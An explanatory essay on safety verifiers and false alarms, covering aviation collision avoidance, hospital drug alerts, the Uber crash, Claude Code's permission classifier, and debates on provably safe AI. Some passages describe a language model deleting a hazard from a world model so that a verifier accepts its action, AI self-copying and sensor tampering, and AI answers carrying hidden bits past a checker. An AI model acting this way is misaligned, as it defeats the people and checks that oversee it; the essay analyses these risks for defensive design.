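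TCAS uses a crude model of the world. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and assumes that the pilot responds after exactly five seconds. As a result, it can raise needless alerts and also fail to respond to real danger. For example, it may raise an alert about an aircraft that is climbing but about to level off 1,000 feet below. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one pilot followed the air traffic controller instead of TCAS. The system didn't detect this and never reversed its advice to the other aircraft.

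The successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a probabilistic model that engineers optimise in advance:

1. Assign probabilities to how each aircraft may accelerate and how long the pilot may take to respond.
2. Set a large cost for a near collision and small costs for issuing an alert, strengthening it or reversing it.
3. Start at the moment of a possible collision and work backwards, finding the advice with the lowest expected cost in each state.
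4. Store the results in a table. In flight, the system consults the table every second and averages over the positions that its sensor readings allow.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that the third step takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer for a model with up to 10 million states. When the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, the best policy is to wait until it is clear which of the two will end up higher, a result that surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. Waiting avoids some unnecessary alerts and some wrong ones.

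In simulations, ACAS X had 47% less collision risk than TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) evaluated a later version for Europe, using simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. Advisories fell by about 60%. The safety benefit rose by 16% to 24% when both pilots followed the advice, and by about 47% when one didn't, as at Überlingen.

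Changing the thresholds in TCAS would have reduced one kind of error but increased the other. ACAS X could reduce both because its model distinguishes encounters that TCAS treated alike. This works only where the model contains the distinction. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X issued over a third more alerts than TCAS for aircraft approaching closely spaced parallel runways, because its developers hadn't modelled such approaches. TCAS was already alerting so frequently on these approaches that pilots often suppressed its advice, according to *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (Smith, 2013).

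Kochenderfer and colleagues thought that a remedy might require more information from the neighbouring aircraft. If 100 encounters look identical to the sensors and one of them will end in a near collision, a rule that alerts in that one must also alert in the other 99, however good the model is. Without new information to separate them, someone has to decide how many false alerts a prevented collision is worth, which in ACAS X means setting the penalties in the second step.

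EUROCONTROL's results show a small degree of this tradeoff. ACAS X issued an advisory in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. EUROCONTROL links the gap to ACAS X's lower alert rate. It found no loss of safety from the gap, because the aircraft in all the missed cases were converging very slowly. TCAS remained slightly safer when both aircraft were equipped and flying between 5,000 and 13,500 feet.

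A table optimised for the lowest expected cost can still contain bad advice. To look for it, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to establish in which configurations of the two aircraft a piece of advice is safe, given precise assumptions about how both will move. They then compared the results with the table and, in a version then under development, found cases where its advice conflicted with their theorem. A conflict isn't always a mistake, because sometimes no safe advice is left. But it gives developers an exact case to examine, whereas Katz and colleagues note that a simulation has to run billions of random encounters to measure a one-in-a-billion failure.

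### Watching the assumptions

Assumptions about sensor ranges, a single processor core and familiar traffic patterns made the models in these examples more precise, but any of these assumptions can become false. The system should check the ones it can observe while it is running.

Some of this checking is slow, because it relies on reports from real flights, which can only improve the next version of a model. EUROCONTROL recommends monitoring ACAS X in service in case future traffic contains risks that were absent from the simulated encounters. TCAS and ACAS X both broadcast a report with every advisory. According to Katz and colleagues, analysis of such reports showed where TCAS clashed with the layout of the airspace, which helped the developers of ACAS X remove many unwanted alerts.

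To protect the current journey, a monitor has to detect the violation while there is still time to act. Suppose the delivery robot uses the walker model and switches to the more cautious one when it detects somebody running. At 2 m/s, the robot needs 5.5 m of clearance from a child running towards it at 4 m/s. If the monitor takes 0.3 s to measure the child's speed, the gap closes by another 1.8 m, so it has to detect the child at least 7.3 m away, which a sensor with a range of 10 m can do. No sensor can help if a child walks to within 4 m and then starts to run, so the monitor justifies using the walker model only if something else rules out that case.

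The other way to make an assumption true is to keep the system away from places where it is false. The operator could switch the robot off for the two hours a day when the local school's pupils are on the street. This is simple and easy to audit, but a robot that normally works twelve hours a day would lose a sixth of its working time. In the earlier log of 100 decisions, planning for running children all day reduced the robot's average speed by only 10%, so the restriction would reduce usefulness more than the pessimism it replaced. It also wouldn't account for a child who comes home early. Operators should count the excluded hours as lost usefulness, because otherwise restricting when the robot runs will always look the same as making the model more precise.

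### Learned abstractions and programs as world models

Engineers built the coarse models in these examples or derived them from a design. If a neural network learns the model from experience instead, someone has to measure how far its transitions differ from the real ones. That measurement would show which rejections to work on. Refining the model may allow an action that was rejected only because of the error added to its predicted risk, but not one whose predicted risk alone exceeds the limit.

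*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* describes current estimates of this error as conservative and often static, because they assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. Its example is a warehouse robot trained mostly in the main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but forklifts use it. An average error measured in the corridor does not account for the forklifts. The proposal is to estimate the error locally, keep updating it, and treat the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data. That seems right, though the proposal comes with no experiments.

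More results exist for world models written as ordinary programs. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a description of the rules and writes code that computes the next state. The system accepts the code if it runs without breaking certain declared conditions. On three small simulated worlds, including a hospital's triage queue, the programs predicted all 24 test runs of 20 steps exactly, while a language model that predicted each step directly got none right. The programs also stayed exact on inputs ten times beyond the usual range, where a neural network trained on 10,000 transitions scored zero.

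A correct program makes no prediction errors that could compound over a long horizon, and auditors can read it. But the three worlds had known rules that could be described briefly. Passing the acceptance check is also far from proof that a program is correct. When Schwoebel and colleagues used a weak language model to write the code, the check accepted every program, though none was correct in all its branches.

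Programs could also make refinement easier to automate. The research plan for foundation world models suggests a loop in which a language model writes the world model as a program, a verifier returns counterexamples, and the language model revises the program. This resembles the method of Clarke and colleagues but lacks its main safeguard, which is that splitting a group can't remove anything the real system does. A rewritten program can leave out real behavior. For example, if the verifier rejects a robot's action because a child might run, the language model can get the action accepted by deleting the child from the program. The loop should therefore accept a revision only if the new program still allows everything in the recorded data, and everything the old program allowed except what someone has separately shown to be impossible.

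## Keeping operators from bypassing the system

A world model can't protect anyone while the operator has the verifier switched off, however well developers refine the model. Operators usually switch the verifier off because it has stopped them many times when nothing was wrong and they have work to finish, and seldom because they are reckless.

Suppose a strict verifier limits the chance of harm to 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the same system without it causes harm at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour. If operators switch the verifier off 10% of the time, the average rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, eleven times the proven limit. A looser verifier that allows 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour but is off only 1% of the time gives an average of about 3 × 10⁻⁵. That is less than a third of the rate with the strict verifier, although anyone comparing only the two proven limits would choose the strict one.

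### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous decisions are usually rare, so even an accurate verifier can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose 1 decision in 10,000 is dangerous, and the verifier flags 99% of dangerous decisions and 1% of safe ones. A million decisions would include 100 dangerous ones, which would set off 99 alarms. The 999,900 safe decisions would set off 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 100 would be real.

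At a 1% false alarm rate, the delivery robot, which decides every half second, would have more than one false alarm a minute. Better detection wouldn't help, because catching every danger would add only one real alarm per million decisions. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

If a person has to act on each alarm, the share of dangers stopped is the share detected multiplied by the share of alarms heeded. A verifier that detects 99% of dangers stops about 50% of them if people heed it half the time. One that detects 80% stops 72% if people heed it 90% of the time. People would have to heed 73% of the first verifier's alarms for it to stop as many dangers as the second.

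This multiplication assumes that people ignore real and false alarms equally often. Operators who can tell them apart will do better, and those who dismiss whatever looks unfamiliar may do worse.

### Crying wolf in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms by warning volunteers of an electric shock and then cancelling it. The next warning frightened them less. In the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues measured behaviour rather than fear. Participants worked on a task while alarms went off, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were real, so when a quarter were real, they responded to about a quarter.

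Matching is a bad policy when a missed danger is far worse than a wasted check, because responding every time is then the better choice. But a designer has to plan for what people actually do. The table below assumes that operators match exactly and that 1 decision in 10,000 is dangerous. It also assumes that the verifier's risk scores for safe and dangerous decisions follow two normal distributions with the same spread, so raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and detection.

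| Safe decisions flagged | Dangers detected | Alarms that are real | Dangers stopped if people match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 9% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 82% | 45% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 65% | 87% | 56% |
| 0.0001% | 46% | 98% | 45% |

The best of these settings for human operators misses a third of the dangers. If the verifier blocks actions by itself and nobody can overrule it, the top row stops the most, though it also refuses the most safe actions. So nobody can choose the threshold without knowing who will act on the result. (The experiments didn't test alarms as unreliable as those in the top rows, so the 1% and 8% are extrapolations.)

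In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named this behaviour *disuse*, meaning the neglect of an automated system, and regarded false alarms as a common cause. They called the opposite error, relying on a system too much, *misuse*. A hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* gave an example of disuse, reporting no fatigue from the alerts because they were so poor that staff didn't rely on them.

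### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have the largest record of people overriding a safety check. When a doctor enters a prescription, software may warn of an allergy, a wrong dose or a dangerous combination of drugs, and the doctor can usually override the warning by giving a reason. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-combination warnings and reported an average override rate of 79.8%.

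Many of those overrides were right. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Where experts checked the overrides against guidelines and patients' records, they judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. The figure was at least 63.4% for allergy alerts but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug combinations. This range suggests that alert quality and the experts' strictness matter at least as much as doctors' patience.

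*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals and found that even the doctors who overrode warnings most often were usually right to do so. Reviewers picked the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and examined eight overrides from each. They judged 338 of the 496 appropriate. Some of the other 158 were serious mistakes, and 26 of the 158 exposed a patient to possible heart damage.

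Even alerts labeled "very severe" can be of poor quality. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital whose software issued 38,409 alerts in that category. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One pairing of two kinds of blood thinner caused almost half of all the alerts. The software also looked for overlapping prescriptions over too long a period and ignored test results that would have ruled out some dangers. A hospital can correct these faults in the model without asking doctors to be more patient with alerts.

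Researchers disagree about whether fatigue causes the overrides. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations on three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The first is that too much uninformative material overloads clinicians, in which case acceptance should fall as alerts and repeats increase. The second is that clinicians get used to an alert, so they should accept it less the longer it has been in use.

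The records supported the first explanation for reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and a further 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. But clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. Clinicians already accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so any effect on those would have been hard to detect.

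Ancker and colleagues also cite conflicting earlier work. In one study, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. But an influential review found no relation across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. All this evidence is observational, so clinicians who get more alerts may also differ in other ways. Removing repeated and irrelevant alerts therefore seems more promising than redesigning old ones to look new.

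Alerts that doctors mostly ignore can still do some good. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an American evidence review, found moderately strong evidence that these alerts reduce medication errors and weaker evidence that they prevent injuries. Researchers know little about how many more injuries the alerts would prevent if doctors trusted them, because only five of the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured what happened to patients.

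Bedside alarms have similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* counts 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. Some hospitals disabled or avoided the alarms because nurses hadn't been able to cope with them in the past.

### Pilots who don't follow TCAS

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system for airliners, prevents a collision only if pilots fly the climb or descent it orders. *What's Going On Up There?*, by EUROCONTROL safety specialists Drozdowski and Michalski, measures how often they do, using radar data from nine million flight hours. Pilots followed only 38% of the orders, and in 58% of cases they didn't follow the order or flew the opposite way.

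Other measurements found higher compliance. *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots, who reported not following 15% of orders. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports that pilots in a flight simulator complied for 96.6% of an order's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. Pilots may overstate their compliance in a survey, and in a simulator they know that somebody is watching. The radar study was also strict about timing. Compliance was much higher 12 seconds after the order, although pilots still failed to fly almost a third of orders correctly.

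False alarms don't explain all of this. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* notes that the radar study didn't examine pilots' reasons. About half of pilots responded too weakly, failing to reach the required rate when TCAS ordered a climb or descent, according to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal. In the survey, the main reason for not following an order was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. Distrust probably contributes, since *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) reports that some aviation organisations want fewer orders in situations where pilots perceive them as unnecessary. An average of 50 aircraft a day also flew with TCAS set to point out nearby traffic without giving orders.

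A verifier that assumes every pilot obeys within five seconds is unsound because some pilots don't, just as the walker model is unsound for children. The world model should include the operator's response, with a range based on measurements.

One remedy is to reduce needless alerts, as ACAS X does. Airbus offers a function that does the same in congested airspace and another that helps crews use the autopilot to follow orders. In Pritchett and Fleming's simulator, a training programme raised compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Automating the response can remove the human delay, but it can still perform badly in a particular manoeuvre. In the simulator, it increased the number of runs with full compliance but greatly reduced compliance with orders to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

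### A bug finder that reports less

Coverity is a commercial program that searches other programs for bugs. Unlike Astrée, the sound analyser that Airbus used, it isn't designed to report every possible error. Its makers found that programmers tended to ignore the tool once more than about 30% of its reports were false. Programmers then dismissed real bugs too, especially ones they didn't understand, which made the tool look even less reliable. Some users lost confidence immediately if the first few reports were wrong.

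The makers therefore aimed for fewer than 20% false reports and usually accepted missing some bugs to achieve this. For years they left out checks for errors between tasks running at the same time because many users couldn't follow the explanations, even though the tool could find such errors fairly easily.

The 30% figure is a rule of thumb from one company's experience, but it is far below the 99% of false alarms in the first example. Airbus engineers could investigate every alarm from Astrée because they had first removed nearly all the false ones. If a sound verifier can't be made that precise, it is better to connect it to an automatic fallback than to a person who will stop reading its alarms.

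### The Uber crash in Tempe

Designers can also weaken a safety system themselves because they are worried about false alarms. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, gives this sequence:

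- **5.6 seconds before impact**, the car's radar detected her. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movements each time it changed the classification. It made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.
- **1.2 seconds before impact**, the software recognised an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency braking, so that a false alarm wouldn't cause a violent manoeuvre. It gave the operator no warning.
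- **0.2 seconds before impact**, the wait ended. The braking that Uber permitted could no longer prevent the collision, and in that case the software was designed only to slow the car gradually and sound an alert.

The car hit her at 39 mph. By a rough calculation from the NTSB figures, the car was about 22 m away when the software recognised the emergency, and hard braking on that road could have stopped it in about 21 m if the brakes had taken hold at once. The car travelled about 19 m during the wait. However, removing the wait alone would have made little difference, because Uber also limited how hard and how abruptly the software could brake. Within those limits, the car would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph.

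Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The reason was potential conflict between the two systems, not false alarms. Their radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming the sensors worked ideally. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

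With both kinds of emergency braking restricted, safety depended on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB names her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. It also describes her distraction as typical of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms this was misuse, or relying on automation too much, whereas false alarms lead to disuse, or relying on it too little. Uber had avoided disuse of the brakes by depending on a person who was prone to trusting the software too much.

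The NTSB accepts that a short wait may be technically reasonable in an experimental system, where false alarms are expected. But something else has to protect people during that second. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed camera footage of the operator.

After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies so that the Volvo's braking could stay on. It phased out the wait and let the software brake hard even when braking would only make a collision less severe. It also brought back the second operator and installed a camera system that detects when the driver looks away for several seconds. None of these changes made the software more likely to treat harmless objects as hazards, so Uber could have made the car safer without accepting more false alarms.

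### Approval prompts for AI agents

AI agents that write software raise the same problem many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this led to "approval fatigue", and users had two ways to avoid it. They could isolate the agent in a *sandbox*, which is safe but needs new settings for each new capability, or they could turn off the permission prompts, which is unsafe in most situations. The sandbox is like a very conservative world model, and turning off the prompts is like working without a world model.

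Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because if 1 command in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of them. Anthropic compares the rate with the 39% of proposed plans that users rejected, which suggests that people do read some requests. But people may reject a plan they dislike without thinking it dangerous.

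A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and during each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, although testers who got through many prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start. All the testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have refused less often than they would in real work.

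Anthropic replaced most of the approval prompts with a classifier that checks each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking for approval. The classifier became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026.

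| Who checks the command | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Testers alone | 143 (13.6%) |
| Classifier alone | 937 (89.0%) |
| Both, either of which can refuse | 943 (89.6%) |

The last row follows from Anthropic's finding that testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. Asking people about every command would therefore have added almost no protection, and 110 dangerous commands would have passed both checks.

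Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agents can run unattended for longer, which is a good reason to want independent replication.

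In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier blocks safe commands, either overall or at the payroll company Gusto, a customer where about 10% of sessions included a block. Without that number, nobody can predict whether users will eventually bypass the classifier too.

Anthropic improved the classifier partly by giving it more information. It can now check whether code is going to a public or private destination, which can determine whether an upload is routine or a serious leak. It can also check whether a command would discard unsaved work. After such changes, its miss rate on attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

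Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Given how the testers performed, this will work only if requests for review are rare and look different from routine ones.

### Tuning the verifier together with its operators

Developers should choose the threshold that prevents the most harm in actual use while still meeting the minimum for useful work. To find it, they need to know the share of dangers detected at each setting, the share of alarms that operators heed, and the share of time the system is switched off. Real dangers are too rare to show quickly how often operators heed alarms, so developers can use harmless test alarms, as Anthropic did. If operators respond correctly to 45 of 50 tests, the true rate is probably between about 79% and 96%. The tests have to resemble real dangers, and operators should know that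 tests occur, because otherwise they may mistake the tests for additional false alarms.

Grading the alerts lets the threshold differ with the stakes. A reasonable scheme has three grades:

1. Record minor doubts without interrupting anyone.
2. Ask a person when that person has information the model lacks, and include the reason for the alarm. A robot might ask whether a gate is locked, for example.
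3. Block irreversible and severe harm automatically, with no override during normal work. Claude Code treats sending private data outside the user's environment in this way.

Hospitals that sorted drug alerts by severity have generally seen doctors accept more of them. But the top grade can be too broad, as it was at the teaching hospital with 38,409 "very severe" alerts. The third grade in particular needs a low rate of false rejections, because operators who can't override an individual block may be tempted to shut down the whole system.

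Sites should record every override, including the alarm, the operator's reason and what happened afterwards. They should also record how long the verifier is switched off, because a site where everyone has disabled it would otherwise report no overrides. Airlines have begun to do something similar, and IATA, their trade association, planned to add pilots' compliance with TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, to its safety dashboard in 2025.

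A rise in overrides should then start an investigation of the model. Suppose operators normally override 20 of every 100 alarms in a week. A week with 32 or more would happen by chance only about three times in a thousand, so it is worth finding out what changed. Common patterns point to different repairs:

| Pattern in the record | Likely fault | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Operators override one kind of alarm nearly every time, and reviewers agree with them | The model lacks a fact | Add the fact or refine that part of the model |
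| Overrides rise for all kinds of alarm at one site | Conditions have changed | Recalibrate on new data from that site |
| Operators override within a second or two and fail the test alarms | Habit | Remove repeats, and block severe cases automatically |
| Reviewers disagree with many overrides of one kind | The explanation is unclear | Rewrite it, then retrain operators |

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* shows how ordinary these faults can be. One hospital alert told doctors to verify a new patient's medication list. It went off whenever a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it, so the only useful thing the doctor could do was dismiss it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* identifies patients who have a recorded allergy but have since tolerated the drug.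 A hospital can use that evidence to remove a particular alert while keeping the alerts for patients who really are allergic.

An override doesn't prove that the alarm was false. Coverity's users dismissed real bugs, and nearly a third of the overrides in the Harvard practices were inappropriate. If developers automatically loosen the model whenever people override it, or train it to predict what people will approve, it will learn their habits along with their knowledge. Someone who doesn't share the operators' deadlines should check a sample of overrides before anyone changes the model. During that review, the delivery robot can keep working at a lower speed, so its operator has less reason to bypass the system.

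## Judging the argument that no setting works in open environments

Tuning a verifier makes sense only if some setting is both safe enough and useful enough to keep. The delivery robot has one on a quiet pavement. Critics of verified AI doubt that one exists for a system that writes software, designs molecules or advises millions of people. At its strongest, their case goes like this:

1. The most useful tasks for a highly capable AI involve computers, people and markets.
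2. Whether an action does harm there depends on details that a simple model leaves out.
3. With a model that leaves them out, a verifier has to reject nearly everything or let some harm through.
4. A model that includes them has to be about as capable as the AI it is supposed to check.
5. Nobody can audit a model that capable, so nobody has good reason to trust it.

If all five claims are true, changing the degree of pessimism only changes how the verifier fails.

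### A program that might be an attack

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, explains an early version of Dalrymple's proposal, in which very capable language models would help people turn scientific knowledge into a formal model of the world. A reader responded with a much smaller goal, a screen that reliably shows which Python program is running on your computer. An AI could submit a program that changes the display by exploiting a *zero-day*, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The reader asked whether the world model would have to contain every zero-day, or whether somebody would have to verify all the software and hardware.

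In an online discussion of the proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, Greenblatt argued that pessimism doesn't help with this example. If the model doesn't distinguish safe code from an attack, the verifier has to forbid both, and the computer never runs anything. Greenblatt thinks a model that could distinguish them would probably have to be nearly as intelligent as the AI.

Changing the permitted risk can't separate programs that look identical in the model, just as it couldn't separate aircraft encounters that looked identical to the sensors. If one of 1,000 such programs is an attack, any limit that blocks the attack also blocks the other 999.

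One reply is that the verifier only has to show that this particular program is very unlikely to exploit a zero-day, not that the computer has none. A program that adds up a column of figures does so little that it might pass even on a flawed machine. If training penalises the AI for programs that can't pass, the AI should learn to write simpler ones. Verification could then work for simple programs, but nobody knows how much useful software is simple enough, and the reader who raised the example doubted that such a method would be competitive any time soon.

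A better answer is to change the computer so that the core of its operating system keeps programs apart whatever they do. The model can then allow any program at all, which makes the uncertainty set as large as possible. The verifier can still prove that the screen is correct, and it doesn't have to refuse anything or recognise attacks, because attacks have nothing to exploit.

Such software exists. Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified components, including the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

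A verified core doesn't cover everything, though. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory cells repeatedly until bits flip in neighbouring cells. A model that treats the chip as pure logic leaves this out. The AI's program may also trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server by sending it a series of ordinary requests. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that it triggers no unknown flaw anywhere on the internet would take a model of every server it might reach.

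So the zero-day argument fails for a closed computer built to be verified, but it still holds for an AI that can send anything over the internet.

### A sequence that might be a pathogen

DNA synthesis is a harder case because the human body wasn't designed to be verified. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier to clear each order, but critics object that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body over years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of a deliberately minimal cell with two billion atoms. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, and nearly all of them are more complicated than that one.

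The simulation would also need data on its starting conditions. Scientists at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

Proponents answer that a safety bound doesn't need such a simulation. To rule out infection, they say, it would be enough to compare every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and show that no pair lets the virus in. This would require modelling a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The check is an over-approximation, and it would also reject some gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. Proponents concede that the check is beyond current abilities.

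Even if the check worked, it would cover only one route to harm. A sequence can also code for a toxin, or somebody can insert it into human DNA with gene-editing tools. Each route needs its own check, and someone has to show that the list of routes is complete.

There are also ways to avoid modelling the body at all:

| Rule for the synthesiser | Harm it can miss | Harmless orders it refuses |
|---|---|---|
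| Refuse listed pathogens | Any pathogen not on the list | Few |
| Make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved | The board's mistakes | Everything the board hasn't assessed |
| Make only what provably can't enter a human cell | Toxins, gene editing and other routes | Some gene therapies, among others |

The approved list is the most practical of these for a laboratory that reorders familiar sequences. Engineers would only have to prove that the machine obeys the list. But if an AI designs 1,000 new sequences a day and the board can assess only ten, the rule delays 99% of the AI's work, however good the proof is.

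### Modelling only what matters for safety

Skalse argues that the model doesn't have to be as capable as the AI, because it only has to predict the variables in the safety specification, and only for the outputs the AI may produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove that a protocol is secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. Skalse suggests similar specifications for AI, for example that the AI never copies itself to another computer or tampers with a particular sensor.

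A world model can be much simpler than the program it is used to verify. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can write down how to play well. A developer could train a network on the rules, estimate how often it gets them wrong, and then verify that a chess program can't lose within n moves against any legal play. Human testers would find only the winning lines they happened to think of. The guarantee would still depend on the learned rules, and the chess program might seek out positions where those rules are wrong, so Skalse would shut the program down as soon as the game contradicted them.

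However, verification can take a lot of computation even when the model is simple. If the opponent has 30 legal moves at every turn, exhaustively checking four of the opponent's moves means following 810,000 lines of play, and checking ten means following about 6 × 10¹⁴.

Greenblatt doubts that the saving carries over to harder tasks, because a safety variable can depend on almost anything else in the world. Similarly, Greenblatt thinks a program that predicts the next word only in scientific papers, and only in lower case, would be just as hard to build as one for all text. Skalse replies that most safety checks need narrow, deep knowledge. For instance, a detailed model of the human body could rule out harmful drugs even if the AI that designed them knew many things the model left out.

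Which of them is right depends on how an action can lead to harm. An earthquake reaches the bridge through the movement of the ground, whatever its cause, so engineers can put a bound on that movement and ignore the rest of geology. An AI that tries to copy itself needs a network connection or a storage device, and people can remove or monitor those. Advice has no such bottleneck, because it can cause harm through anything the reader decides to do next.

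Even for bridges, a narrow specification leaves a lot out. Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge fell in 2024 when a container ship lost power and hit one of its piers, and an earthquake model wouldn't cover that kind of collision. The rules of bridge design also depend on the designer wanting the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could probably find a design that obeyed every written rule and still fell down. An AI that searches for the cheapest design that passes might produce one like that by accident.

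### People as sets of possible behaviours

To model people, Dalrymple and colleagues would list what someone might do instead of predicting what they will do. This works best where physics or rules keep the list short. A chess opponent can make only legal moves, and a pedestrian has a top speed, although even with that limit a robot can still freeze in a crowd.

A person who reads an AI's message may do anything a person can do, including something terrible. A verifier that works from a list of every possible reaction therefore has to reject every message. To shorten the list, someone has to show which reactions a message can't cause, which requires the model of human psychology that the list was meant to replace.

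Proponents accept part of this argument. They don't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. They also consider it a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless the differences between people average out.

Electricity demand illustrates averaging. Suppose 10,000 households each use 1 kW on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kW. If they vary independently, total demand averages 10,000 kW with a standard deviation of only 100 kW, so a grid controller can plan for nearly any total demand without understanding any of the households. But if the controller also sets prices, it can make thousands of households switch on their heaters in the same minute. The model then has to cover how households respond to the controller's prices, which past demand may not show.

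The verifier can also limit what an AI can do to people through its answers by requiring a proof that a solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. If 1,024 plans would pass, each choice can convey ten bits, and 1,000 such choices can convey a message of about 200 words. A power grid schedule has far more than 1,024 acceptable versions, so the method suits mathematical questions much better than planning.

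### One working plan against every possible plan

In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI devises complicated plans and carries them out reliably. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if the world is predictable enough for that, people can build a sufficiently accurate model of it.

I̶n̶ practice the two tasks are not equally hard.

A defender has to rule out every harmful plan that could pass the check, because an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a server has 20 serious flaws, and the defender's tools have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The tools then have about a 36% chance of finding all 20. An attacker who knows one remaining flaw can exploit it reliably without knowing anything about the rest of the server.

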